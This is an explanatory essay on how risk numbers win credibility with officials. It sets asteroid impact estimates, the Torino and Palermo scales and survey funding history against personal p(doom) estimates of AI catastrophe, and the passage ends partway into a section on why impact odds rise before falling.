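# Risk Numbers and Credibility: Asteroid Scales, Pandemic Models and Probabilities of AI Catastrophe

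## What makes a risk number defensible for an official?

A risk number is an estimate of how likely a harmful event is, how much harm it would do, or both. Governments use such numbers to decide which dangers deserve money and rules. They need them most for disasters that are so rare, or have never happened, that officials cannot judge the odds from experience, such as a large asteroid impact, a severe pandemic or a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. Astronomers calculate their numbers from orbits and counts of past impacts, and epidemiologists run models of how infections spread. Most figures for AI catastrophe are the personal judgements of researchers and executives.

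Early in 2025, an official asked about the asteroid 2024 YR4 could answer that it stood at level 3 on the Torino scale, which rates the threat from a single asteroid or comet from 0 to 10 for the public. The official could add that no object had ever rated above level 4, as the Florida radio station WOKV reported. An official asked about AI finds figures from 0% to above 90%. People in the field use the term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone estimating such probabilities is making a wild guess.

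A number is defensible when an official who is challenged on it can say what event it refers to, who worked it out and how, and how wide its range of uncertainty is. This is a less demanding standard than being correct, and neither guarantees the other.

### Probability, frequency, severity and expected loss

Probability is how likely a stated event is within a stated period, from 0 (impossible) to 1, or 100% (certain). Out of a hundred asteroids that each have a 1% chance of hitting the Earth on a given date, about one would hit.

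The average frequency of an event can be used to estimate the chance that it happens in a given period. NASA estimates that level 10 impacts on the Torino scale, which could threaten civilisation, happen once per 100,000 years or less often. Dividing the period by the average gap between impacts gives a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 in any year, and about 0.1% over a century. This method becomes inaccurate when the period is close to the average gap. NASA expects a level 8 impact, which destroys a locality, about once in 50 years, so division would make one certain in every 50-year period. If impacts happen independently of one another, the chance of at least one in *t* years, when the average gap is *T* years, is 1 − e^(−t/T). For a 50-year period and a 50-year gap, that is 63%, which leaves a 37% chance of no impact.

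Severity is the harm an event would do if it happened, measured in deaths, money or some other unit. An asteroid impact that would kill a million people has a severity of a million deaths whether the odds are one in ten or one in a billion.

Expected annual loss multiplies the yearly probability by the severity. If an impact that would kill a million people has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, its expected annual loss is 10 deaths. A flood that comes one year in ten and drowns 100 people has the same expected annual loss, but a minister would see the two risks very differently. The flood will probably happen during the minister's career, and past floods leave records. The impact almost certainly won't happen while anyone now in government is alive, and its 10 deaths a year are an average over a period far longer than written history.

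The same multiplication works for a disaster that can happen only once. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, considers a case in which mathematicians lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%. With more than eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. Gowers presents the 0.1% as a supposition. If the true reduction were a hundred thousand times smaller, the expected number would be about 80. When the severity is this large, the result depends almost entirely on the probability, and therefore on where the probability came from.

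### Three ways to ground a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) distinguish three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic.

The most familiar way to estimate a probability is to count past events. An insurer who wants the chance that a driver will crash looks up how often similar drivers crashed. The past cases used for the estimate are called the reference class. The insurer might include everyone in the same city, or only people of the same age with the same type of car, and the estimate could shift by perhaps 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class gets harder as events get rarer. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that one could still count failed negotiations,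 withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. There is no reason to expect those classes to give the same rate.

A forecaster can also derive the probability from a model of the mechanism. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who knows that a thief is smashing six plaster busts to find the one with a jewel inside. Holmes can calculate the exact odds of catching the thief at a given house without any record of earlier bust-smashing, because he has a complete model of the thief's behavior, which forecasters seldom have in real situations.

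Asteroid estimates combine the two methods. Scientists use thousands of observed small impacts to work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They extend that relationship to large impacts that nobody has observed, and separately estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because asteroids are a purely physical system, and they warn against expecting it to work for other threats to human survival.

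Without a usable reference class or model, the only remaining method is expert judgement, in which someone who knows the subject estimates the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss such estimates for AI as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a judgement needs a basis in past cases or theory just as much as a calculation does, and that calling it a judgement merely excuses the forecaster from explaining that basis. This seems right, but the other two methods also involve judgement, because someone has to choose the reference class or decide that the model is good enough. The methods differ in how much of the judgement an outsider can see and dispute.

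A private person may not need a forecaster to explain a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tip for the Kentucky Derby, which the listener is free to ignore. But a government that acts on a forecast imposes burdens on people who never accepted it. If it restricts the open release of AI models, for instance, it owes an explanation to the companies and users harmed by the restriction, and officials can get that explanation only from the forecaster.

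### Why exposed officials like rules

Officials also have reputations to protect, and the "giggle factor", or fear of ridicule, makes them avoid risks that sound like fiction. Lindley Johnson, who later became NASA's first Planetary Defense Officer, was an Air Force major when he published a paper in early 1994 on how to push an asteroid off course. He recalls in Air & Space's *Defenders of the Planet* that the idea of an impact on the Earth still "had a bit of a giggle factor" at the time. A number may not stop the ridicule, but it lets an official point to a procedure rather than a private fear.

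In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials and professions adopt strict quantitative rules mostly under pressure, when outsiders don't trust their discretion. The usual explanation is that they admire physics or that the rules give better answers. Rules look impersonal, and anyone who follows them should reach the same result, whether or not it is true. This makes it harder to accuse the person who did the calculation of favouritism. In a summary of the book, Porter describes quantitative objectivity as a form of standardisation that uses rules to limit what is personal and subjective.

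The best example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose history is retold in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996). The Corps built dams and waterways, and members of Congress who wanted projects for their districts did not look closely at its calculations. In 1936 Congress required by law that the benefits of every flood-control project exceed its costs. As the sums of money grew, so did the opposition. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, sent representatives to the hearings and made the Corps explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and interest-rate assumptions. They won few of these disputes, but the Corps could no longer rely on its authority alone.

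Then the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, produced rival numbers for a large dam that both wanted to build on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them depended on the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control. Each agency measured benefits in its own way, and their results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. As a remedy, economists and officials worked out uniform methods under the supervision of the Bureau of the Budget, and both agencies lost some of their independence.

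If Porter is right, people who already trust one another have much less need for rules. *In Numbers We Trust* (Ravetz 1997), a review of Porter's book, cites high-energy physicists, who rely on detailed knowledge of how reliable each colleague is, and Victorian actuaries, who persuaded the British government to settle for informal understandings. The same reasoning may apply to p(doom), which began as shorthand within a small community. A bare "20%" can mean a good deal to a colleague who knows the speaker's assumptions, but a legislator hears only the percentage and has no rule for recovering the assumptions behind it.

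Ravetz argues that when analysts hide the uncertainty in their inputs, the output is meaningless however careful the calculation, and people believe it simply because it is a number. The review cites the calculations behind the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, as an example. Ravetz thinks environmental risk assessment, by contrast, has gained strength by admitting that values and assumptions affect its results. An official is therefore safer giving a range than a suspiciously exact figure.

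### What makes advice count

Porter explains why officials want numbers. The best-known answer to whether a number then changes any decision comes from research on environmental policy. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) found that scientific advice is more likely to be effective when its intended audience sees it as salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. A companion paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), defines these terms.

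Salience is relevance to a choice someone has to make. Farmers need to know when the rains will come as well as how much rain to expect. In 2013 NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, told a House committee that the agency had found only about 10% of the asteroids big enough to destroy a city, and that at current budgets it would miss Congress's deadline by ten years (*NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress*, Physics Today, 2013). Those figures bore directly on a decision the committee could influence. An accurate number can still lack salience. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

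Information is credible when its audience thinks it is scientifically sound. Few politicians can check this themselves, so they rely on proxies such as who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. Open disagreement among experts damages credibility because opponents of a policy will point to it.

Legitimacy is the perceived fairness of the process. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries questioned its work because so few of their scientists and concerns were represented. Asteroid warnings have some protection against this complaint because the United Nations endorses both the International Asteroid Warning Network and the group of space agencies that plans deflection missions, as Fox, NASA's head of science, told the House science committee in 2025.

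Cash and colleagues hold that advice has to reach a minimum level on all three, and that more of one does not make up for too little of another. Raising one can also lower another. For example, scientists who keep their distance from politicians protect their credibility but may end up answering questions that no politician is asking.

The evidence consists of more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, which applies the same criteria to volcanologists' ranked alerts. Case studies can show well how advice fails, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does. There is also some circularity, since Cash and colleagues observe that people more readily find information credible when others already do. A government that acts on a number may therefore make it more believable.

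### Five tests

These arguments suggest five questions for testing whether an official can use and defend a risk number. A danger can be real even if every number for it fails these tests.

1. Is the event defined? Tetlock's rule for forecasts, as Harford describes it, is to tie the prediction to an objective measure and set a deadline. Many p(doom) figures have neither. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

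2. Is the method public? An outsider should be able to follow the steps from the evidence to the figure, and see how uncertain the inputs are. The railways forced this on the Corps of Engineers. A forecaster who reports a considered hunch may be quite honest about it and still leave the official with nothing to show a critic.

3. Do independent teams agree? The Kings River dispute shows what happens when they don't. Agreement counts for less, though, if everyone has used the same method or seen the same earlier estimate. Uniform rules could stop two agencies from quarrelling without making their shared answer any more accurate, so the useful case is one where teams work separately and still come out close together.

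4. Does new evidence move the figure? NASA's own wording for level 3 of the Torino scale includes the forecast that new telescopic observations will most likely bring the object down to level 0. The official knows in advance what sort of evidence to wait for. Narayanan and Kapoor see little evidence that could shift anyone's estimate of AI catastrophe in the same way, and suspect that forecasters mostly keep the beliefs they started with.

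5. Is a response attached? The Torino scale also serves as a guide to how experts, governments and the public should react, as The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)* explains. At level 3 an object merits the attention of officials if the encounter is less than ten years off, and at level 7 international contingency planning is in order. NASA has a procedure of its own as well, which Air & Space describes: it informs the White House of any asteroid with a 1% chance of impact. Above 1%, on the president's order, it informs Congress and, if the object might hit American territory, the federal emergency agency. Someone who hears a p(doom) of 10% gets no such instructions, and would get none if the figure rose to 20%.

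## How did impact-frequency estimates win asteroid surveys public money?

When astronomers first gave Congress figures for the asteroid threat, they also proposed building telescopes to look for asteroids. According to NASA's *Introduction* to the resulting report, the House of Representatives had asked NASA in 1990 how to find asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit and how to deflect or destroy any that threatened the Earth. The report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison, 1992), argued that the yearly chance of a large impact is extremely small but that the consequences are bad enough to justify preparing. This argument depended on an estimate of how often such large objects hit the Earth, although nobody has ever seen one do so.

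### Craters, telescopes and fireballs

The longest record of impacts is on the Moon, which has no weather or moving crust to erase its craters. Astronomers count the craters above a given size on a lava plain, then divide by the plain's area and by its age, which they know from dated lunar samples. This gives a rate of crater formation. They then estimate the size of the projectiles from the craters and adjust for the Earth's greater size and gravity. A crater is typically 10 to 15 times as wide as the object that made it, according to NASA's *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, a chapter of the 1992 report. The result is an average over some three billion years. *Dealing with the Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Harris and colleagues, 2003) cites lunar samples suggesting that the rate has varied by up to a factor of four, so the average may not match the present rate.

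Telescopes show the asteroids that exist now, but every survey misses some. One correction works like a wildlife census. If a survey finds 100 asteroids and 60 of them were already in the catalogue, the catalogue presumably held about 60% of the population, so a catalogue of 500 would imply a total of about 830. This method tends to underestimate the total because surveys keep finding the same easily seen asteroids. Other teams simulate a survey on a computer, calculate what fraction of an assumed population it would detect, and scale up the number actually found. Around 2001, estimates from these methods ranged from 689 to 1,227 near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km. Morrison, Harris and colleagues settled on 1,000, give or take 200.

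Astronomers infer even an asteroid's size from its brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. Together with the counting errors, this makes the number of asteroids above a given diameter uncertain by perhaps a factor of three.

Morrison, Harris and colleagues estimated the impact rate from the 244 known asteroids over 1 km that cross the Earth's orbit. They calculated that these asteroids would make 273 passes in a century within a tenth of the Earth-Sun distance from the Earth. The Earth fills only about one part in 5.5 million of a disc with that radius, but its gravity pulls in extra objects, which raises the number of hits by two-thirds. The known asteroids should therefore hit about once in 1.2 million years. At the time, the catalogue held roughly half of the estimated population, so the full rate is about one impact in 600,000 years.

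Surveillance satellites record objects a few metres across exploding in the atmosphere. Astronomers estimated from 136 such fireballs between 1975 and 1992 that the largest in a typical year releases as much energy as about 10 kilotons of TNT, close to that of the Hiroshima bomb. That figure could be wrong by a factor of ten.

A power law joins these records into a single line. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, fitted one to the rates that the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison published in *Nature* in 1994, and the Palermo scale uses it as its background rate:

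f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

Here f is the number of impacts per year with an energy of at least E megatons of TNT. Each tenfold rise in energy makes impacts about 6.3 times rarer. The formula gives an impact of a megaton or more every 33 years, and one of 200,000 megatons or more about every 580,000 years.

The line between the fireballs and the kilometre-sized asteroids was largely interpolated, and later estimates have changed most in this range. In 1908 an object exploded over Tunguska in Siberia and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest. In 1992 NASA estimated that such events happen once every 300 years. The National Research Council's *Risk Analysis* (2010) gave an interval of about 2,000 years, because newer surveys had found fewer mid-sized asteroids than a straight line predicts. But some simulations suggest that the Tunguska object released only 3 to 5 megatons, rather than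 the usual estimate of 10 to 20. If so, the interval drops back to a few hundred years.

In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) followed five million simulated asteroids for 150 years, and three hit the Earth. Scaled to an estimated real population of 22,800 objects over 140 m, that rate gives one impact in about 11,000 years. The figure is uncertain because there were so few hits. Two would have made it 17,000 years, and four about 8,000. Two other recent studies give 25,000 years, and the astronomer Ernst Öpik's 1958 estimate works out at 22,000. Nugent and colleagues conclude that the estimates have stayed roughly constant for 80 years. That somewhat overstates the agreement, since the highest estimate in their comparison is 50 times the lowest. But the estimates have not drifted up or down even though astronomers have discovered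 thousands of asteroids in the meantime, which is a better check than most risk numbers for unseen disasters have had.

### The size at which an impact becomes a global disaster

Astronomers know much more about how often large asteroids hit Earth than about what an impact would do. The 1992 report defined a global catastrophe as an impact that would, for example, destroy most of the world's food crops for a year or kill more than a quarter of humanity. It put the threshold at an asteroid diameter between 0.5 and 5 km, "perhaps near 2 km".

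According to climate models built to study nuclear war, about 10 billion tonnes of very fine dust in the stratosphere would chill the planet enough to ruin harvests. Brian Toon of NASA then calculated that a fast object would have to be 1 to 1.5 km across to throw up that much. Both steps extrapolate from volcanoes, bomb tests and the much larger impact that probably killed the dinosaurs, and no model can reliably predict how well trade and government would hold up in a worldwide famine. The National Research Council thought there might be no well-defined threshold size, since the effects probably depend on the season and on whether the object hits land, sea or ice.

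This greatly affects the risk, because under the power law an impact by an object over 4 km is about 28 times rarer than one by an object over 1 km. In *The Impact Hazard*, Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) accepted that range of sizes and so put the interval between catastrophes at anywhere from 100,000 to several million years. Their best estimate of a person's lifetime risk of dying in an impact was 1 in 20,000, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000.

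The threshold also determines which asteroids to look for first. Their formula implies that the blast from a land impact kills 4.6 times as many people when the energy rises tenfold, but impacts that powerful are 6.3 times rarer. Big asteroids would therefore cause slightly fewer blast deaths per year on average than small ones, although tsunamis complicate this in the middle of the range. Big asteroids rank first because of the assumed famine, so the ranking that justified a search for kilometre-sized objects depends on the least certain part of the calculation. A land impact of a million megatons would kill about 20 million people directly, and the famine raises the total to 1.5 billion.

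### Average deaths per year

NASA adopted an estimate of one globally catastrophic impact every 500,000 years "for purposes of discussion", and warned that the true frequency might be twice as high or only a tenth as high. If such an impact killed a quarter of today's eight billion people, two billion would die, which averages 4,000 deaths a year over 500,000 years. Each person's yearly risk of dying this way would be 1/500,000 × 1/4, or 1 in 2 million.

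With the smaller population of 1992, the estimate was 2,500 deaths a year worldwide, about 125 of them American. The report compared this with roughly 100 American deaths a year from tornadoes and 50,000 from car accidents. Tunguska-sized impacts added only 150 deaths a year worldwide. In *Nature*, Chapman and Morrison put the chance of a catastrophic impact in the next century at about 1 in 10,000. The press picked up their comparisons. In *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball told readers of the Independent that they were as likely to die in an impact as in an aeroplane crash, and that impacts were a much greater threat than fireworks or terrorist bombs.

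The obvious objection is that asteroids don't kill a steady number of people each year. A tornado figure summarises deaths that happened, whereas *The Danger from Asteroid Impact*, a page by the asteroid-warning project ATLAS, explains that its average of 1,000 deaths a year refers to a billion people killed at once. The 1992 report itself stressed that the measure was artificial, because it strictly applies only if the population and other causes of death never change.

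People also misread the interval between impacts. In 1992 researchers surveyed 200 University of Oregon students who had first read press articles on the subject. When told to expect a civilisation-threatening impact every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years, 38% agreed that no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years. A third of the students found the statement unbelievable because they thought nobody could predict so far ahead. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but Morrison, Chapman and Slovic admit that many of their scientific colleagues also assumed that no such impact would come for thousands of years.

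Nugent and colleagues report only the chance that an object over 140 m hits somewhere on Earth during a 71-year life, rather than averaging the deaths. By their rate, this chance is about 0.6%, which they note is higher than a person's chance of being struck by lightning. That comparison can also mislead, because the asteroid figure includes impacts far from the person, such as in the Pacific.

Defenders of the average say it serves only a limited purpose. The National Research Council calls it an objective way to compare, to the nearest power of ten, risks that operate on very different time scales. Morrison, Harris and colleagues go further and say that policy does not need precise estimates, because the real risk isn't statistical. A large asteroid either is or isn't on course to hit the Earth in the next century, and astronomers can find out with telescopes decades ahead. The average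 only has to be large enough to make looking worthwhile. This reply seems persuasive to me for asteroids, though it depends on there being something definite to look for.

### From death tolls to search targets

The 1992 plan called for six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors, at a cost of about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. According to NASA's executive summary of *The Spaceguard Survey*, they would find more than 90% of the threatening asteroids over 1 km within two decades. In 1994 Congress asked NASA for a plan to locate every such object. A group led by the geologist Eugene Shoemaker proposed finding 90% in ten years, and NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report* included a suggested five-year budget. NASA committed to the goal in 1998. The 1 km threshold was cautious, since it was roughly the smallest size that could plausibly cause a global disaster.

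The goal of finding 90% of large asteroids was awkward because nobody knew how many there were. The 587 in the catalogue in January 2002 were 73% of the population if it numbered 800, but only 49% if it numbered 1,200. Fortunately, estimates of the total had fallen from between 1,500 and 2,000 to about 1,000, which brought the goal within reach of telescopes much smaller than those in the 1992 plan. By 2010 astronomers had found nearly 85%, and NASA announced in 2011 that it had passed 90%.

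The National Research Council calculated that a search 85% complete cuts the estimated average toll from over 1,000 deaths a year to 91. The estimate falls because astronomers can remove asteroids they know will miss from the pool of unknown objects, which accounts for almost all of the remaining 91 deaths. The Council compares this to looking both ways before crossing a street.

In 2003 a NASA Science Definition Team estimated the risk that would remain after the first search. It simulated impacts at random places on a map of the world's population, with separate estimates for blast, tsunamis and global effects. Three-quarters of the simulated impacts killed nobody, because they hit the sea or empty land. The team then compared the losses a further search could prevent with the price of various telescope systems. It recommended a search that would remove 90% of the remaining risk from objects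 under 1 km, which in practice meant finding 90% of those over 140 m. Congress wrote this target into the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005, with a deadline of 2020. The Council later warned that much of the estimated danger from objects 300 to 400 m across came from tsunamis, and that better models might reduce it considerably, but the legal target stayed at 140 m.

NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. Nugent and colleagues counted 11,186 known objects of that size in January 2025, about 49% of their estimated total. Published estimates of the share found by 2023 range from 38% to 55%. Since none of the known objects has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth, the search has cut the risk of a surprise impact by about the share of objects found.

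### Did the numbers win the money?

The dates suggest that calculating the odds of an impact was not enough to persuade Congress to pay for surveys. NASA held a workshop on impacts at Snowmass, Colorado, in 1981. According to Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, the impact rates and disaster threshold presented there were close to those of the early 1990s. But the proceedings were never published, and Congress did not ask for a study until nearly a decade later. When Congress received the study, it did not buy the six telescopes. The search that finally met the goal relied mainly on telescopes with mirrors of about a metre, some supplied by the Air Force.

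Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 is a serious rival explanation. It had broken into at least 21 pieces, which hit Jupiter in July 1994 and left scars visible through telescopes on Earth for months. The House science committee approved its request for a 1 km search in the same week. Two Hollywood films about impacts followed in 1998, the year NASA adopted the goal. Morrison, Harris and colleagues, who had campaigned for the search themselves, credit the scientists' advocacy "with timely publicity" from the comet and the films. This admission carries some weight because they had every reason to credit their own calculations. Still, the request of 1990 cannot be explained by the comet, since nobody discovered the comet until 1993. The 90% target and the 1 km cut-off also came from the risk estimates, since nothing about Jupiter's scars suggests either figure.

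The 2005 law shows the same division. Its size limit came directly from the 2003 study, although its timing may owe something to the asteroid Apophis. In December 2004, astronomers' calculations of Apophis's orbit briefly suggested a real chance that it would hit the Earth in 2029. But five years after the law passed, the National Research Council complained that governments were still unwilling to pay for a concerted search, even though the cost was tiny compared with the rest of the federal budget.

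The airburst over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. It came too late to have caused either target, and the object was only about 20 m across, far smaller than those the law requires NASA to look for. It may well have helped increase later budgets. NASA's spending on the search had already risen from about $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million in 2012, and it doubled in 2014. But the 2014 budget also included a plan to capture a small asteroid, for which NASA needed to find a candidate, so the airburst can't have been the only cause of the increase.

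On this evidence, the estimates determined what the public money was spent on, while visible events had more influence on when it arrived. The low price made both easier. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro argued that refining the estimates was worth doing especially because it was so cheap, and a rough calculation supports them. The 1992 plan was expected to remove up to 75% of a risk that averaged 2,500 deaths a year, for $10 million a year in running costs. That is about $5,000 for each expected death averted, assuming that a threatening asteroid can be deflected once found and leaving out the cost of deflecting it. If catastrophic impacts were ten times rarer than NASA assumed, the figure would be about $53,000, still far less than American regulators were willing to spend to save a life.

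## How do the Torino and Palermo scales work, and did they make warnings credible?

Astronomers had won their telescopes with impact rates for asteroids in general. With those telescopes they began to find particular asteroids that had a small chance of hitting the Earth on a particular date, and they had no agreed way of telling anyone. In March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the Minor Planet Center, the clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that 1997 XF11, which was more than a kilometre across, would pass very close to the Earth in October 2028 and that a collision was not out of the question. The New York Post's headline on 13 March was "Kiss your asteroid goodbye". Within about a day of Marsden's announcement, astronomers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had calculated from the same observations that an impact in 2028 was practically impossible. Others had found the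 asteroid on photographs from 1990, which moved its predicted closest approach out beyond the Moon.

The alarm was also about the wrong year. Chesley and colleagues reanalyzed the observations available in early March 1998 and found that the most significant possible impacts all fell between 2039 and 2048. The most likely, in 2040, had a 1 in 50,000 chance, and the 1990 photographs ruled it out too.

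### From a hazard index to the Torino scale

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, had been working on the problem for several years. In an interview for Salon's *Why do the odds of asteroids hitting Earth keep fluctuating* (2025), he recalls astronomers wondering whether to keep quiet about an object with odds such as 1 in 20,000 until more observations ruled out an impact. Binzel thought this was wrong, and also unworkable, because the observations are public and anyone who can calculate an orbit could announce the result. *We don't want to keep an asteroid secret* (Wilkins, 2025) argues further that nobody would trust astronomers who kept such secrets. But when astronomers spoke openly, different astronomers would describe the same number in different words, and the public would think they disagreed.

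In 1995 Binzel presented a hazard index running from zero to five at a United Nations conference, where it drew much discussion but little enthusiasm. He took advice from colleagues and science journalists and extended the index to ten points. A workshop of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) adopted it in Turin in June 1999, fifteen months after the XF11 alarm, and the scale took the city's Italian name, Torino. MIT News' *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters* reported at the time that no known asteroid had ever rated above 1.

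### The Torino grid

Astronomers need two numbers to find an object's Torino level: the probability that it will hit and the energy it would release. They plot these on a chart divided into eleven numbered regions. The main dividing lines lie at probabilities of 1% and 99%, and at the energies of objects roughly 100 m and 1 km across, which separate local, regional and global destruction. In simplified form the chart looks like this:

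| Damage if it hits | Chance below 1% | Chance of 1% to 99% | Chance above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0 or 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Regional | 0, 1 or 2 | 4 or 5 | 9 |
| Global | 0, 1, 2 or 6 | 7 | 10 |

The Torino scale's levels fall into five colour bands. Level 0 is white (no hazard), and level 1 is green (normal). Levels 2 to 4 are yellow (meriting astronomers' attention), levels 5 to 7 are orange (threatening), and levels 8 to 10 are red (certain collisions).

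Below a 1% probability of impact, the boundaries between levels slope, so a large object reaches a given level at a lower probability than a small one. In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (Binzel 2000), level 1 corresponds to a probability comparable to the chance that any object of that size will hit in a given year. Binzel told Salon that this chance is perhaps one in a thousand for an object about 60 m across. An object that would release less than a megaton is rated 0 even if it is certain to hit, because it would mostly break up in the atmosphere.

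The Torino scale's sharp boundaries produce some odd rankings. *Scaling Surprise in the Southern Skies*, a post on the blog The BS Detector, compares a 5 km asteroid that has a 98% chance of hitting Earth with a 25 m asteroid that has a 99% chance. The larger one rates a 7, though it would wreck civilisation, while the smaller one rates an 8 and would damage a town.

A Torino level does not include the date of the possible impact. An object due in 90 days gets the same level as one due in 90 years, and the scale does not apply beyond a century. Binzel proposed that astronomers always report the date with the level. NASA's current wording also ties some of the advice to the time left. Governments may need contingency plans if a level 5 encounter is less than ten years away, or if a level 6 encounter is less than thirty years away.

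### The Palermo formula

Specialists needed something finer, because they were finding so many possible impacts that nearly all of them rated 0 or 1. Chesley and colleagues presented their alternative at a conference in Palermo in 2001. They meant it for professionals, and said explicitly that it was not for communicating with the public. The formula is:

P = log₁₀ [ p / (f × T) ]

Here p is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and f is the yearly background rate of impacts with at least the same energy E, given by their power law, 0.03 × E^(−0.8). The formula compares p with f × T, which is roughly the chance that an impact at least as powerful will happen in the meantime, based on the long-term average for all asteroids and comets. A value of 0 means that the two risks are equal, +1 means that the predicted impact's risk is ten times the background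 risk, and −2 means that it is a hundredth of the background risk.

For example, JPL's impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, 7.84 years before the possible impact. An asteroid of typical density, about 55 m across and striking at 17 km a second, would release about 7.8 megatons of energy.

- f = 0.03 × 7.8^(−0.8) ≈ 0.0058 a year, or one impact in about 172 years
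- f × T = 0.0058 × 7.84 ≈ 0.0455
- p / (f × T) = 0.031 / 0.0455 ≈ 0.68
- P = log₁₀ 0.68 ≈ −0.17

Even at its peak, the risk from the asteroid was about two-thirds of the average background risk of an equally or more powerful impact over the same years.

That result is too uncertain to justify two decimal places. Astronomers then thought the asteroid was between 40 and 90 m across, and over that range, with the same density and speed, the value runs from about −0.5 to +0.35. The background rate matters even more. If objects of this size hit once in a thousand years, as Binzel told Salon, the value rises to about +0.6, or four times the background risk. An error in that rate hardly affects the ranking of asteroids with similar energy, because it affects them all, but it matters a good deal to anyone who treats a positive value as the threshold for worry.

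Chesley and colleagues thought Palermo values above 0 should reach the general public and perhaps concern it, values between −2 and 0 would be of moderate public interest, and values between −5 and −3 were for professionals only. Their most extreme example is the asteroid Eros, which may have a one in a million chance of hitting the Earth about a million years from now. Eros is so big that the expected energy, the probability of impact times its energy, is 160 megatons. Its Palermo value is still only −3.9, because many other asteroids will hit the Earth first over those million years.

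### Two scales and some frightening words

When the Palermo scale was about a year old, it helped cause the kind of alarm that the Torino scale was meant to prevent. In July 2002 a reporter found calculations on a NASA website showing that the asteroid 2002 NT7 might hit the Earth on 1 February 2019. Its Torino level was on the border between 0 and 1, but several British and American news organisations led with the fact that its Palermo value was the first ever to be positive. Because the scale was so new, Mulligan and Chapman, in *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, liken this to calling an air crash in 2001 the worst transport disaster of the century. CNN switched to the Torino scale within hours, but the coverage stayed confused. Further observations removed the threat within days. Mulligan and Chapman advised copying seismologists, who have argued fiercely among themselves about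 how to measure earthquakes while the public hears a single magnitude.

The 1999 version of the Torino scale used ambiguous wording. It described level 1 as "events meriting careful monitoring". Binzel told Rayl (2005, *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*) that astronomers took this to mean somebody should keep tracking the object, while other people thought scientists were worried and were watching to see whether everyone would die. Levels 2 to 4 were described as "meriting concern", but the scale didn't specify whose concern.

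Binzel and colleagues around the world spent about a year rewriting the Torino scale's text, which they published in late 2004 and announced in April 2005. Level 1 now describes a routine discovery that poses "no unusual level of danger", and levels 2 to 4 merit astronomers' attention but not necessarily anyone else's. The new text also states at each of the lower levels that further observations will very probably reduce the object's rating to 0. In MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, Binzel stressed that the calculations behind the levels were "exactly the same".

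Binzel had also followed the criticism of the US government's colour-coded terrorism alerts, which never told people what to do, and he tried to avoid the same fault in the revised Torino scale. But the case for the new wording came from complaints and headlines, and Binzel cited no survey of how ordinary readers understood either version.

Some critics thought better wording could not solve the problem. In Britt's *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, Benny Peiser, then at Liverpool John Moores University, said that both scales tend to flag objects before astronomers have enough data to know where they are going, and that the reliability of the observations matters more than the probability or the size. Marsden had proposed the Purgatorio Ratio in 2003 for the same reason. It compares how long astronomers have tracked an object with how long remains until the possible impact, so an asteroid seen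 for three days that might hit in sixty years scores low whatever its probability of impact. Binzel replied that both the Palermo scale and the Purgatorio Ratio still need a scientist to interpret the result, whereas a reporter can look up a Torino level in a table.

### Why the odds rise before they fall to zero

Peiser's objection has merit because of how impact probabilities behave. A few nights of observation leave a range of possible orbits, so on the date of the encounter the asteroid could be anywhere along a thin line in space.

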